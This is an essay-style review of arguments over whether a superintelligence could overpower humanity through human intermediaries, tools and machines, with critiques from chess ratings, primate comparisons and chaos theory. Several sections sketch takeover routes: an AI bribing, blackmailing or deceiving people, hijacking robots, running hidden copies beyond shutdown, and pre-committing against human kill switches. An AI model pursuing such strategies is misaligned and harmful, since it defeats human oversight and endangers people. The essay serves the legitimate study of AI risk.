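# Could a superintelligence act on the world through people, tools and machines? The argument and the indirect-influence objection

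## The claim, the objection and the terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive work. Some people who study artificial intelligence fear that such a system could overpower humanity. An old question is how a program that outputs text, code and commands could do anything physical. Those who fear this outcome usually answer that people and machines would do the physical part for it. Critics accept that this can happen but doubt that it amounts to control.

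An everyday case has the same structure. A woman who cannot leave her room has a phone, a bank account and a leaking roof. She calls a roofer, describes the leak, agrees a price and sends the money, and the roof is fixed by the end of the week. Her direct output is what she produced herself, which was speech and a payment instruction. Intermediaries are the people, programs, machines or physical processes that turn someone's output into a further effect. Here they were the roofer, the bank's software, the van and the curing of the sealant. A channel is a kind of route from output to effect. She used payment, but she might have used persuasion, by convincing a nephew to do the repair for free, or deception, by tricking an insurer into sending someone. Indirect influence is any effect that comes about through one or more intermediaries, so all of her effect on the roof was indirect.

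For an AI system, direct output means text, code, and commands to any devices on the other end of its connections. A chatbot that only answers questions has text alone. An agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools towards a goal, can also send its output straight to other programs, without a person reading it first. (Nick Bostrom's phrase "direct and indirect reach", from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sounds related but concerns which forms of superintelligence could go on to create the others, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains.)

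Writers differ on how intelligent a system must be to count as a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, describes a system that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, "or even" the combined intelligence of humanity. Defining the system as smarter than all of humanity combined assumes much of what the argument has to show, because a system that can outthink any single person still has billions of other people to deal with. The definition at the start of this section uses the lower threshold.

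### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that a body is dispensable runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has some output that reaches people or machines.
2. People, software and machines act on outputs of that kind, and some of those acts have physical effects.
3. A better mind chooses better outputs: whom to approach, what to write, what to order.
4. Therefore the lack of a body is little limit on what a superintelligence could bring about.

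The assumption that the system has some output is modest, since nobody would pay to build one that had none. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, describes a very cautious arrangement in which a machine is kept in a sealed cave with no internet connection, and only trained security staff have contact with it. The staff then ask it for a cancer cure. If they use the answer, millions of people will take a chemical that the machine chose.

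People and machines in modern economies do act on such outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to one of its critics, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. The reply lists things that anyone can do over an internet connection: trade shares, email subordinates, hire freelancers or permanent staff, telephone people, and rent computers in the cloud.

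The argument depends most on the step about better minds, which is also its least precise step because it is only a comparison. A stronger chess player beats a weaker one, but at noughts and crosses the best conceivable mind can only draw against a child who has learned to play properly. How much a system gains by choosing better outputs depends on the task and on how the intermediaries respond, and the premise specifies neither. When the intermediary is a person following advice, researchers can measure part of the gain as uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system's help than without it. For the rest of the gain, the word "little" in the conclusion covers a very wide range.

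### Three strengths of the claim

The most modest claim in that range is that a system with only text output can cause some physical effects through intermediaries. This follows directly from the premises. The example of the woman with the leaking roof would be enough to prove it, because the system doesn't need to be cleverer than she is.

A middle claim is that such a system can do about what a capable organisation working remotely could do. This requires more of the system, which has to run accounts, contracts and many parallel jobs for months, and keep the trust of people who never meet it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, bases his argument on roughly this kind of system, which has no body but can do anything a human could do working remotely from a computer.

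Capable organisations are formidable, but the world already contains many of them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* compares AI systems with corporations, which can do far more than any individual, have goals that differ from humanity's, and seek power. Corporations cause problems, but organised groups of people can deal with those problems. Anyone who moves from the middle claim to a stronger one has to explain why such groups could not also deal with the problems an AI system causes.

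The strong claim is that a superintelligence could bring about almost any physically possible outcome through intermediaries, including overpowering humanity. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close to this claim in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that a sufficiently powerful mind, "given any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would easily gain overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. He counts an ordinary internet connection as such a channel. On this view, the system relies on intermediaries only at first.

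The numbered premises do not support that conclusion without three further assumptions. The first is that skill at steering intermediaries keeps rising well above the human level, with no early ceiling like the one in noughts and crosses. The second is that enough of the necessary people and firms would respond to that skill even when the outcome ruins them, or would never learn the outcome. The third is that the plan would be completed before others could stop it. These are assumptions about degree, and they often go unstated. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the physical limits of such systems, says that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power is practically unbounded.

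Karnofsky bases his case for the strong claim on the number of AI systems. He supposes that they are no more able than people and borrows cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He puts that number at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Instead of superhuman cunning, the argument assumes that the copies act together and that they find somewhere to run where nobody can switch them off. Karnofsky openly stipulates the first assumption and argues for the second with sketches of how it might happen, which he calls speculative.

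Experts disagree about the strong claim. The "extinction doctrine" described by Amadori and colleagues includes a very similar view, that humanity will lose control of a superintelligence and be unable to regain it. Holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of the work that people now do, but not to produce technology that would let one party prevail over all the others. Views on the claim do not simply track how alarmed people are about AI. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's largely critical review of a recent book by Yudkowsky and a colleague, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but criticizes other assumptions that the book does not defend.

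### How Yudkowsky and Soares argue it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On a page of the book's online supplement titled *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they answer that being on a computer with an internet connection is not much of a limitation.

They begin with the help an AI could get from people. If it can interact with users or the wider internet, it could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping, or just ask them. They mention crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison, and a few incidents in which chatbots have already prompted groups of people to act, mostly without trying to. They then argue that an AI with direct use of the internet can do whatever a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer.

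Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so a clever enough system could use existing robots well. It could get control of them by hacking or by manipulating the people in charge, and companies might also hand over fleets of robots voluntarily. On this view, a slow arrival of superintelligence would not be reassuring, because there would be more robots to take over by then. They add that a superintelligence might not need robots, since a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

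They attribute the doubt to a failure of imagination. They say that people who picture an AI stuck in a box do not credit it with even the resourcefulness those people would show in its place.

This is a convincing case for the modest claim and a fairly good one for the middle claim, but it gives less support to anything stronger. A long list of channels shows that a system blocked on one route could try another, but not how much it could achieve through any of them, or how reliably. The charge of lacking imagination is fair against someone who has never asked what they could do with a phone and a bank account. It is weaker against someone who has asked and still has doubts, because a person who imagines getting things done from a locked room, by hiring a roofer for example, tends to assume that the roofer will turn up.

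### The objection

Some people think software cannot affect the world at all. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AI might disempower humanity, summarizes their view that computers cannot hurt anyone because they have no arms and legs. *Memetic Judo #2*, a guide to answering such people, gives a slightly fuller version, in which a strong AI has very limited options for affecting the real world as long as nobody puts it inside a robot body. The modest claim is enough to refute this view, and so is the point, also made in *Memetic Judo #2*, that a dictator could not invade a country on his own either.

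People who raise the indirect-influence objection accept that a superintelligence could use a phone and a bank account and hire a roofer. For the sake of argument, they also accept that a superintelligence could exist. They then point to what can go wrong at every step between the system's output and its effect on the world. These doubts come from several authors and have no settled collective name. Kevin Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) makes a different objection, that superhuman AI is a myth.

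One objection is that a superintelligence would depend on people, who can refuse to help. The best-known version comes from Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated it in June 2026. Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking, a physicist whom illness had left almost unable to move, could not have got his cat into a carrier against its will, however well he understood cats. He thinks an AI on a server is in the same position because it "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". MIRI answers that the AI could hire someone to fetch the cat, and that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. That is true, but the same capacity lets a person ask what the job is for and call the police.

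Willing helpers also fail. Cegłowski's example is the Australian army's attempt in the 1930s to massacre emus with machine guns mounted on trucks. The soldiers cooperated, but the birds scattered and the attempt failed. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side, as people's slow progress against rats suggests. That seems right over a long enough run.

But a covert plan may not have a long time to work, and delay is a separate reason for doubt. However fast a system thinks, it has to wait for sealant to cure and for a roofer who has other customers. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, not a strong authority but a clear one, extends this point to invention by arguing that almost any important device has faults that appear only when somebody builds it.

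Finally, every intermediary is a possible witness. A bank may question a transfer, or a contractor may mention an odd client to a friend. People who learn of the plan can then shut down servers, freeze accounts and warn the others. Karnofsky guesses that an AI takeover would have some warning signs, but he is not confident that people could act on them, because in civil wars and revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win.

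The doubts are stronger in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The whole plan then has about a 35 per cent chance. If the system can try each step twice, each step's chance rises to 99 per cent and the plan's to about 90 per cent. Refusal and failure therefore do not refute the strong claim by themselves, because a patient system can try again.

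Trying again takes time, though, and each refusal leaves someone who could report the approach. If one refusal in twenty leads to a report, the chance that nobody has reported anything after a hundred refusals is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 per cent. A small plan can still succeed through retries. A plan to overpower humanity probably involves many more approaches, unless it needs very few people or the system is so good at choosing them that hardly anyone refuses. Defenders of the strong claim tend to assume one or the other. The links also aren't really independent, because one public warning could turn a thousand helpers against the plan at once.

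The dispute over indirect influence is about whether an AI system would have the power to do harm, not whether it would want to. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* treats these as separate premises, one that the goals of advanced systems may tend to be bad and another that such systems will likely have the power to achieve their goals against the will of humans. The parties to the dispute mostly assume the bad goals. Karnofsky, for example, asks his readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that band together to overthrow humanity, and then to work out what would happen.

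## The comparison with human hands and tools

People who hold the strong claim often support it by comparing a superintelligence with the human species. A human without equipment is slow, has blunt teeth and can do little against a lion. Yet humans now largely decide where lions live, because they made tools with their hands, used those tools to make better ones, and worked together. On this view, humans succeeded because of the mind that directed the hands. A superintelligence on a server has no body, but its mind would be better than any human's, so it would find its own equivalent of hands.

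### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky tells the story from the animals' side in an essay also titled *The Power of Intelligence*. Five million years ago, the ancestors of lions and wolves fought with teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns, venom and camouflage, and no species had an ultimate weapon. Then came the "Squishy Things", which had none of these, and an observer would have had excellent reasons to dismiss them. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree and far too big to touch DNA. Cutting stone takes steel, and their bodies could neither secrete steel nor get hot enough to melt metal. Yudkowsky then challenges his readers to say why an AI with an internet connection should need a robot body to do anything that matters.

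The imaginary observer checks whether fingers can do each job directly. He doesn't consider that fingers might make a tool that makes a second tool that does the job. Anyone who only lists what text cannot do directly is making the same mistake.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who ask where an AI would get money. He says the first humans did not find banknotes in the forest. Humans invented money, and it works for them, but not for mice or wasps, because humans keep believing in it. This example supports his case less well than the one about steel because money, unlike steel, works only on people who accept it, and banks can freeze it.

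Yudkowsky gives a longer treatment in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argues that people hear the word "intelligence" and think of Einstein, when they should think of the difference between humans and mice. Someone who thinks of Einstein may conclude that a gun beats intelligence, and forget that intelligent creatures invented guns. Humans beat lions and wolves by changing the contest so that claws hardly mattered.

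In the same chapter, Yudkowsky imagines a critic who says that a fast mind is no great threat because it cannot operate machinery faster than it can order human hands to work. He replies that signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and calculates that a brain could in principle run a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

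He then asks readers to picture a human civilization locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with very slow alien tentacles. The people inside would put all their creativity into finding the shortest way to build faster manipulators outside. A fast AI would likewise use human hands as a slow first tool for making a faster one. His candidate for the faster tool is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that works on single molecules.

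This is a good account of what the people in the box would want, but whether they could get it depends on the outside world, particularly on whether a short route exists. At a million times normal speed, they could think for more than 19,000 years while waiting a week for a roofer, but that would not make the roofer arrive any sooner.

### The chimpanzee version

Chimpanzees have hands too, which counts against the sceptical reply that hands, rather than minds, made the difference. This is one reason the comparison with them is so popular. The website Clearer Thinking (2023) argues that chimpanzees are faster and stronger than people, but people have power over the world because of intelligence, learning and coordination. It adds that if people build AI systems that are better at all three, people may one day be in the chimpanzees' position.

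Yudkowsky adds that humans have about three times the brain of a chimpanzee and six times the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning. Natural selection worked on the ancestors of humans at a fairly steady rate for millions of years, but he says they crossed some threshold a few tens of thousands of years ago and went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Chimpanzees are "only a hairbreadth away" in evolutionary terms, yet humans ended up with all the technology. If such a small change in the brain had such large results, a system only somewhat more intelligent than a human might be far more powerful.

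He is more careful with this comparison than many people who repeat it. He lists three kinds of "unreliable metaphors" for the powers of an AI. The first is based on differences between individual people, so the AI is like a genius who files patents and plays the stock market. The second is based on differences between past and future civilizations, and the third on differences between species. He thinks the species metaphor is the closest of the three, but admits that it doesn't lend itself to detailed stories. He uses it mainly as a rule for engineers, who should build an AI that would do no harm even if it had absolute power. Engineers can sensibly follow that rule without predicting that an AI will ever have such power.

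The chimpanzee comparison is a statistically weak basis for prediction because it rests on one case. The first contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, looked for other cases in an opening post labelled "underinformed musings". Chimpanzees share their range with lions and leopards and are presumably cleverer than both, but they don't dominate either, and the big cats fairly often kill them. The contributor knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it.

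A later participant objected that all these animals have a low level of intelligence, where other traits matter more, and that only humans have passed the point at which intelligence brings very large advantages. That may well be right, but it replaces the claim that the cleverer party wins, which would apply to any superintelligence, with the claim that a party past a certain threshold beats one that isn't. Humans are already past the only known threshold, and comparing them with chimpanzees can't show whether there is a higher one.

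### Where human power came from

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Magnus Vinding argues that the known threshold consisted of two changes, neither of them simply a better brain. Humans acquired symbolic language, which let them state and pass on complex ideas. They also began to build on their ancestors' inventions, whereas other tool-using animals start again in each generation. He calls both changes zero-to-one steps, which a species can take only once. After a species goes from no physics to physics, for example, it can only improve its physics. Humans took a similar step when they went from using no energy beyond their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year.

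Vinding also points out that chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory, and that the two steps came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Early humans could presumably have learned calculus if someone had taught them.

If Vinding is right, the gap between an AI and humans could not be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because humans already have physics, even if an AI could be better at it. He thinks this matters for understanding as well as for power. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who disagrees with people who expect future machines to be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson answers that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding at all, while people have it, along with whole sciences of minds. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of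 a computer the size of a solar system. Physicists can already state limits on how much it could calculate and how quickly it could send a message to the next star.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks of a superintelligence as magic, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because understanding an opponent in general terms does not prevent defeat. For example, a club chess player can study how grandmasters win and still lose to them.

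The idea of a zero-to-one step is also hard to apply. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concedes that chimpanzees teach one another a few things, so someone could describe human culture as an enormous increase in something that already existed. And a defender of the strong claim can name abilities that humans lack completely, such as making a working copy of an experienced mind. That may be the next zero-to-one step or just a cheaper way of training staff. Nobody has a rule for telling in advance which new abilities will matter as much as language did.

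The timing of human success supports Vinding's main point. Another participant in the discussion quotes David Chapman's book *Better without AI*. Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. A participant dates the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago and the start of farming to about 12,000 years ago, which means the species spent about 94 per cent of its existence without farms, and longer still without cities or writing.

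Chapman goes a little too far. As one participant objects, hunter-gatherers had sophisticated tools and methods of preparing food. Before anyone farmed, people had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in tropical Africa. But those early successes depended on fire, clothing and hunting methods, which people mostly learned from each other. The same participant cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers dying in places where the local hunter-gatherers knew how to live. Henrich also describes isolated groups that became too small and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats because they had fewer people to learn from, even though their brains had not changed.

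Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, considers what this means for a single clever machine. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks from across the oceans, furniture and electronics. The intelligence of the many people who lived in the time between them produced most of what Bob enjoys.

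According to Grace, a system twice as smart as any person would not get technology twice as good, because each individual contributes only a tiny part of the technology everyone shares. It could only buy a larger share of what everyone else can buy too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician whom other scientists regarded with awe.

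Grace adds some evidence that high intelligence gives individuals only limited power. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Yudkowsky, however, holds that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. If humans differ so little in intelligence, their salaries are weak evidence of what a much larger difference could do.

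### The evidence from chess

Both Grace and Vinding use chess to argue that the human range is wider than that. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If a player is rated *d* points below an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Vinding puts an early beginner's chess rating at about 300 and the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. He cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would be rated about 3600. On these figures, the beginner is 2,582 points below Carlsen, who is only 718 points below the best possible machine. The history of computer chess is consistent with a wide gap between beginners and champions. Programs could beat human novices in the 1950s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997, when they had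 about a million times more computing power.

A ceiling of 3600 now looks too low. Enthusiasts who run tournaments between chess programs have rated recent versions of Stockfish at around 3600 or somewhat higher. These ratings come from games between machines and aren't exactly comparable to human ratings, but a program that people are still improving is unlikely to be at the limit. But Vinding's comparison doesn't depend on the exact number. If the true ceiling were 4000, Carlsen would be 1,118 points below it, still less than half his distance from the beginner.

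In chess, the best humans are far above the worst, which counts against Yudkowsky's picture of the human range as a small dot. But the gap between humans and Stockfish, which looks small on Vinding's scale, is still wide enough for the human to lose almost every time. A deficit of 718 rating points gives an expected score of about 1.6 per cent, and a deficit of 1,118 points gives about 0.16 per cent. If the contest resembled chess, a superintelligence as far above people as Stockfish is would almost always win, even if it were not as far above them as people are above chimpanzees.

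Most contests are unlike chess, which has fixed rules, equal starting forces and a small board that both players can see in full. A grandmaster with plenty of time should beat an engine that starts without its queen, even though the engine plays better chess. An AI system that tried to overpower humanity would begin with far less money, territory and legal standing than its opponent. Chess also leaves out indirect influence, because the pieces always go where the player puts them, whereas people can ask what an instruction is for. Vinding himself says that chess is a limited game and does not represent all relevant abilities.

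The chess figures make it useful to ask how much room there is above the best human performance in any other task. Grace calls this headroom and thinks it varies a great deal. She suggests that forks already provide most of the value a fork can provide, so a brilliant fork designer would achieve little. But in a contest against an opponent, even a slight advantage can keep producing gains. She guesses that the tasks that matter for power have a lot of headroom, but she regards the question as open.

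### Culture, copies and speed

Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison can accept that culture made humans powerful and still think the conclusion stands, because an AI system would have that culture from the start. Language models already train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Grace, a critic of the comparison, guesses that AI systems would easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She concedes that the mistake of attributing human power to individual intelligence may then make little difference to the outcome.

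The knowledge a superintelligence inherited from people would have gaps, because people learn a good deal by copying habits and by working next to someone who knows the job. Grace gives the example of a factory, which lets its owner profit from what the builders knew even if nobody wrote it down. A participant in the online discussion remarks that a modern language model could not have done very much in 1950, without an internet to learn from. By learning what humans know, a system could match human experts in many fields at once, which no person can do. To go further, it would have to add to human knowledge, which usually takes experiments as well as thought.

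An AI's ability to copy itself is a more direct reply to Grace's argument about Alice and von Neumann. Training a human expert from scratch takes 20 to 30 years, as another participant notes, whereas an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. If great achievements need a society, enough copies could form one. Grace agrees that the total amount of new mental work matters. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would fall between those extremes. They would need computers, which at the start belong to people. They might also share the same blind spots, whereas Alice's descendants didn't because they led very different lives.

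A participant who thinks speed could matter as much as copying offers a more down-to-earth example than Yudkowsky's box. Someone wakes up for one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of these days, the world would have changed so much that they would find it hard to follow. The example is quite effective because the difference in speed is only about thirtyfold. But the participant adds that the comparison works only if fast AIs fill the whole world. A single fast mind among slow people would instead wait a month for each reply.

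Together, these replies are enough to defend the idea that AI systems could become more capable than humanity, but they do so by giving up the original picture of a lone mind that succeeds through intelligence alone. The AI now needs humanity's knowledge, a very large number of copies and the hardware to run them, all of which come from human society.

### How hired people differ from hands

A healthy hand does what its owner intends, but a hired person may ask for reasons, be talked out of the job by someone else, or refuse. The comparison makes this difference easy to miss because "hands" can mean body parts or workers. Software and machines are more like physical hands, since they carry out any valid command, but they do this for whoever has the password, and their owner can change it.

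Working animals would be a closer comparison than hands because they have wills of their own. People still got oxen to pull ploughs and dogs to herd sheep, which is evidence that a cleverer party can steer a reluctant one. However, this took many generations of breeding, and the animals could not find out what people had planned for them.

Hands also give immediate feedback. Someone threading a needle feels and sees each miss and corrects it within a fraction of a second. A system that works through a contractor has to wait for a reply, perhaps for a day, and learns only what the contractor noticed and chose to mention. At one exchange a day, three months of work would allow about 90 corrections, fewer than a potter makes in a few minutes at the wheel. Cameras and sensors would shorten the delay where someone has installed them, so the difference is one of degree and may shrink.

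Unlike tools, people have interests, so even a helper who never refuses may overcharge, cut corners, keep a copy of the instructions or sell the story to a newspaper. But those interests are also why anyone can hire people, and hired people bring skills that no tool has. A roofer needs only an address and a description of the leak, while a hammer has to be guided through every blow. This is a great advantage over hands for a system that has never repaired a roof, and Yudkowsky understates it in his comparison.

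Humans had hands before they had technology, and those hands may have been essential to developing it. The first toolmaker could pick up a stone without needing an account, a supplier or anyone's permission. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* mentions that elephants and killer whales also pass on learned behaviour, but that their bodies may not be suited to discovering fire or agriculture. If so, a good mind with the wrong body can go a very long time without developing technology.

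An AI system could use technology that already exists instead of developing it from scratch, so the comparison with killer whales is too pessimistic about what it could do. But nearly everything it could use has an owner, unlike the stones that early humans made into tools. Grace stresses that people get their power from society partly through their place in it, for example as employees, citizens or presidents, and that humans may choose not to grant AI systems such places. The owners of AI systems may also keep any wages the systems earn. A system could try to get round these barriers by deceiving people.

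### A ledger for the comparison

The comparison does show that a mind can do more than its body alone would allow. Humans have walked on the Moon and can edit DNA, and nobody could have predicted either by examining their hands. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss an AI system just because it produces only text. The comparison also gives some reason to expect ways to affect the physical world that no one has thought of yet, since the imaginary observer of the animals would not have thought of steel.

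The comparison with human hands and tools does not show how far a superintelligence's reach would extend. Yudkowsky asks how likely it is that AI will cross the whole gap from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at the level of human genius. Stopping at exactly that level does look like an odd coincidence. But even if a system passed it, we wouldn't know how much power each further step would add, because the human case provides no measurement above the human level.

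The comparison also doesn't show how fast the process would go. Humans needed many thousands of years and failed constantly along the way. They could keep trying because a hunter whose spear broke could usually make another one. An AI would think much faster, but nobody knows how much of that time humans spent thinking and how much they spent trying things out, so nobody can say how much time a faster mind would have saved.

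The comparison is no evidence about whether a superintelligence could keep its plans secret, because humans never needed secrecy from animals. They could sharpen spears in full view of a mammoth because no animal could have worked out what the spears were for and warned the other herds. A plan that depends on roofers, banks and laboratories has to get past people who can work out its purpose and warn others.

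Lastly, the comparison does not show what happens against opponents who also plan. Lions did not study humans, agree on a common policy, keep flint out of their reach or use human weapons against them. People can do the equivalent against an AI, including using AI tools of their own. The cleverer planner also does not always win. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel beats a rational opponent, however brilliant, because the opponent's best remaining choice is to swerve. Humans might use such a commitment against an AI, for instance by arranging in advance for a data centre to lose power if certain alarms go off, but the AI could try to commit itself first.

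## Limits of prediction and experiment

A plan can fail without any opponent because the planner doesn't know enough about the world. To get a particular result through a chain of twenty events, a superintelligence would have to know fairly well how each event will turn out. Some critics argue that it could not get that knowledge by thinking alone, because parts of the future are unpredictable in principle and because people mostly learn how things work by experiment, which takes time and equipment.

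### How small errors grow

Physicists call a system chaotic when small errors in a prediction about it grow exponentially. For example, when a ball bounces between obstacles, each collision might multiply the error in its predicted position by ten. If someone measures the ball's starting position to within 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, the prediction is off by 10^-9 metres after one collision and by a metre after ten. With an instrument a thousand times more precise, the starting error would be 10^-13 metres and would reach a metre after thirteen collisions, only three more than before.

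More generally, if the starting error is *e* and each collision multiplies it by *k*, the number of collisions before the error reaches some size *E* is

log(*E*/*e*) / log *k*.

The starting error appears only inside a logarithm, so even a huge reduction in it has little effect.

The factor of ten is made up, but *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) derives a similar one from the geometry of an idealised pinball table. The table has three round disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, at least 5 centimetres apart. Because the disks are curved, a ball that is slightly off its predicted path hits the surface at a slightly different angle, and its direction after the bounce is wrong by twice that difference. The error then grows as the ball travels to the next disk. If *R* is the radius and *L* the distance between disks, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*,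 which is 5 for this table. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Quantum mechanics limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed, but the limit is much less strict for heavy objects. For a pinball of about 80 grams, a rough calculation puts it near 10^-17 metres. Heninger uses an atom's width, which is too large, and concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. The smaller limit hardly helps predict the game, since ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces.

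### The argument from Laplace

The pinball piece is part of a larger investigation of chaos for the research group AI Impacts. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, is the introduction to that investigation. It opens with a section titled "The Power of Intelligence", like Yudkowsky's essay, but the section argues in the opposite direction.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, for which "nothing would be uncertain". If the world were that predictable, a clever enough system could exploit its regularities to excel at anything. Heninger and Johnson reply that even in a world with exact laws, approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to predict a chaotic system for long, even approximately. For example, they write that after about ten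 days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

The authors' second reason why a superintelligence might not be much better than people at some tasks is that those tasks leave little room for improvement. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, and predicting next month's weather is too hard for anyone. The authors accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room to do better than people.

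Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people, which makes it relevant to indirect influence. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether this makes the whole brain unpredictable, but Heninger and Johnson think it probably does for some important aspects of behaviour. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person.

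Most schemes don't need precise control, though. A salesman who knows that about three in a hundred customers will buy doesn't have to know what any one of them will do next Tuesday. Heninger and Johnson concede that such overall statistics are often predictable in simple chaotic systems, although in messier systems the statistics themselves can shift unpredictably. People also work to make themselves predictable to one another, with contracts, salaries and appointments. We can fairly safely predict that a roofer will turn up on the agreed day a month from now, even though we can't usefully predict what he will be thinking.

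### Control by feedback

Someone who can keep correcting a system does not need to predict it far ahead. Suppose a player can measure the position of the ball in the first example only to the nearest millimetre, but can push it back to within a millimetre of the desired path after every collision. The error never exceeds a centimetre, however long the game lasts. Without the corrections, it would reach a metre after three collisions. Engineers control hot plasma in fusion experiments the same way, by adjusting magnets many times a second.

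Skilled pinball players do something similar, as Heninger points out. They catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A proof that nobody can predict 13 bounces between the disks is therefore weak evidence about how high a player can score. Someone trying to influence events in the world could likewise prefer methods that usually work as expected.

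Feedback works only if the controller learns of an error while it is still small enough to correct. In the example, the error grows tenfold between corrections if the controller corrects it after every collision, and a millionfold if it does so only after every sixth. News and instructions therefore have to travel quickly compared with how fast the situation changes. A system that received one reply a day from its contractors could probably manage a building site but not a riot, because a riot changes much faster.

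Some actions cannot be corrected once they are taken. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It did so far more often than he intended and disabled thousands of machines, and he had no practical way to stop it. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer programming mistakes, but it would still be guessing about computers it had never examined.

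Secrecy also makes feedback risky. A plotter who wants to know whether a laboratory technician has followed an odd instruction has to ask the technician, ask someone else or find a camera. Each check gives somebody another chance to notice the plot, so a secret plan has to rely more on prediction than an open one.

A planner can partly get around the limits of prediction by choosing goals that tolerate surprises. An arsonist in a dry forest doesn't need to know where each flame will go. This is one reason causing damage is easier than building something, and chaos offers little protection against a system whose only goal is harm. A system that must also survive and run the world afterwards needs many specific things to go right, and would need feedback for most of them.

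### Thinking without new data

Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing scientific literature. Experiments produce contradictory results, and scientists need further experiments to resolve them. A cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists have to build enormous machines to study subatomic particles, and Kelly says even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider.

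Reasoning can sometimes lead to discoveries without new experiments. Einstein arrived at general relativity, his theory of gravity, largely by thinking, and one of its first successes was to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. Someone clever enough could probably make other discoveries from old data. But many physicists accepted general relativity only after astronomers photographed starlight bending round the Sun during an eclipse in 1919.

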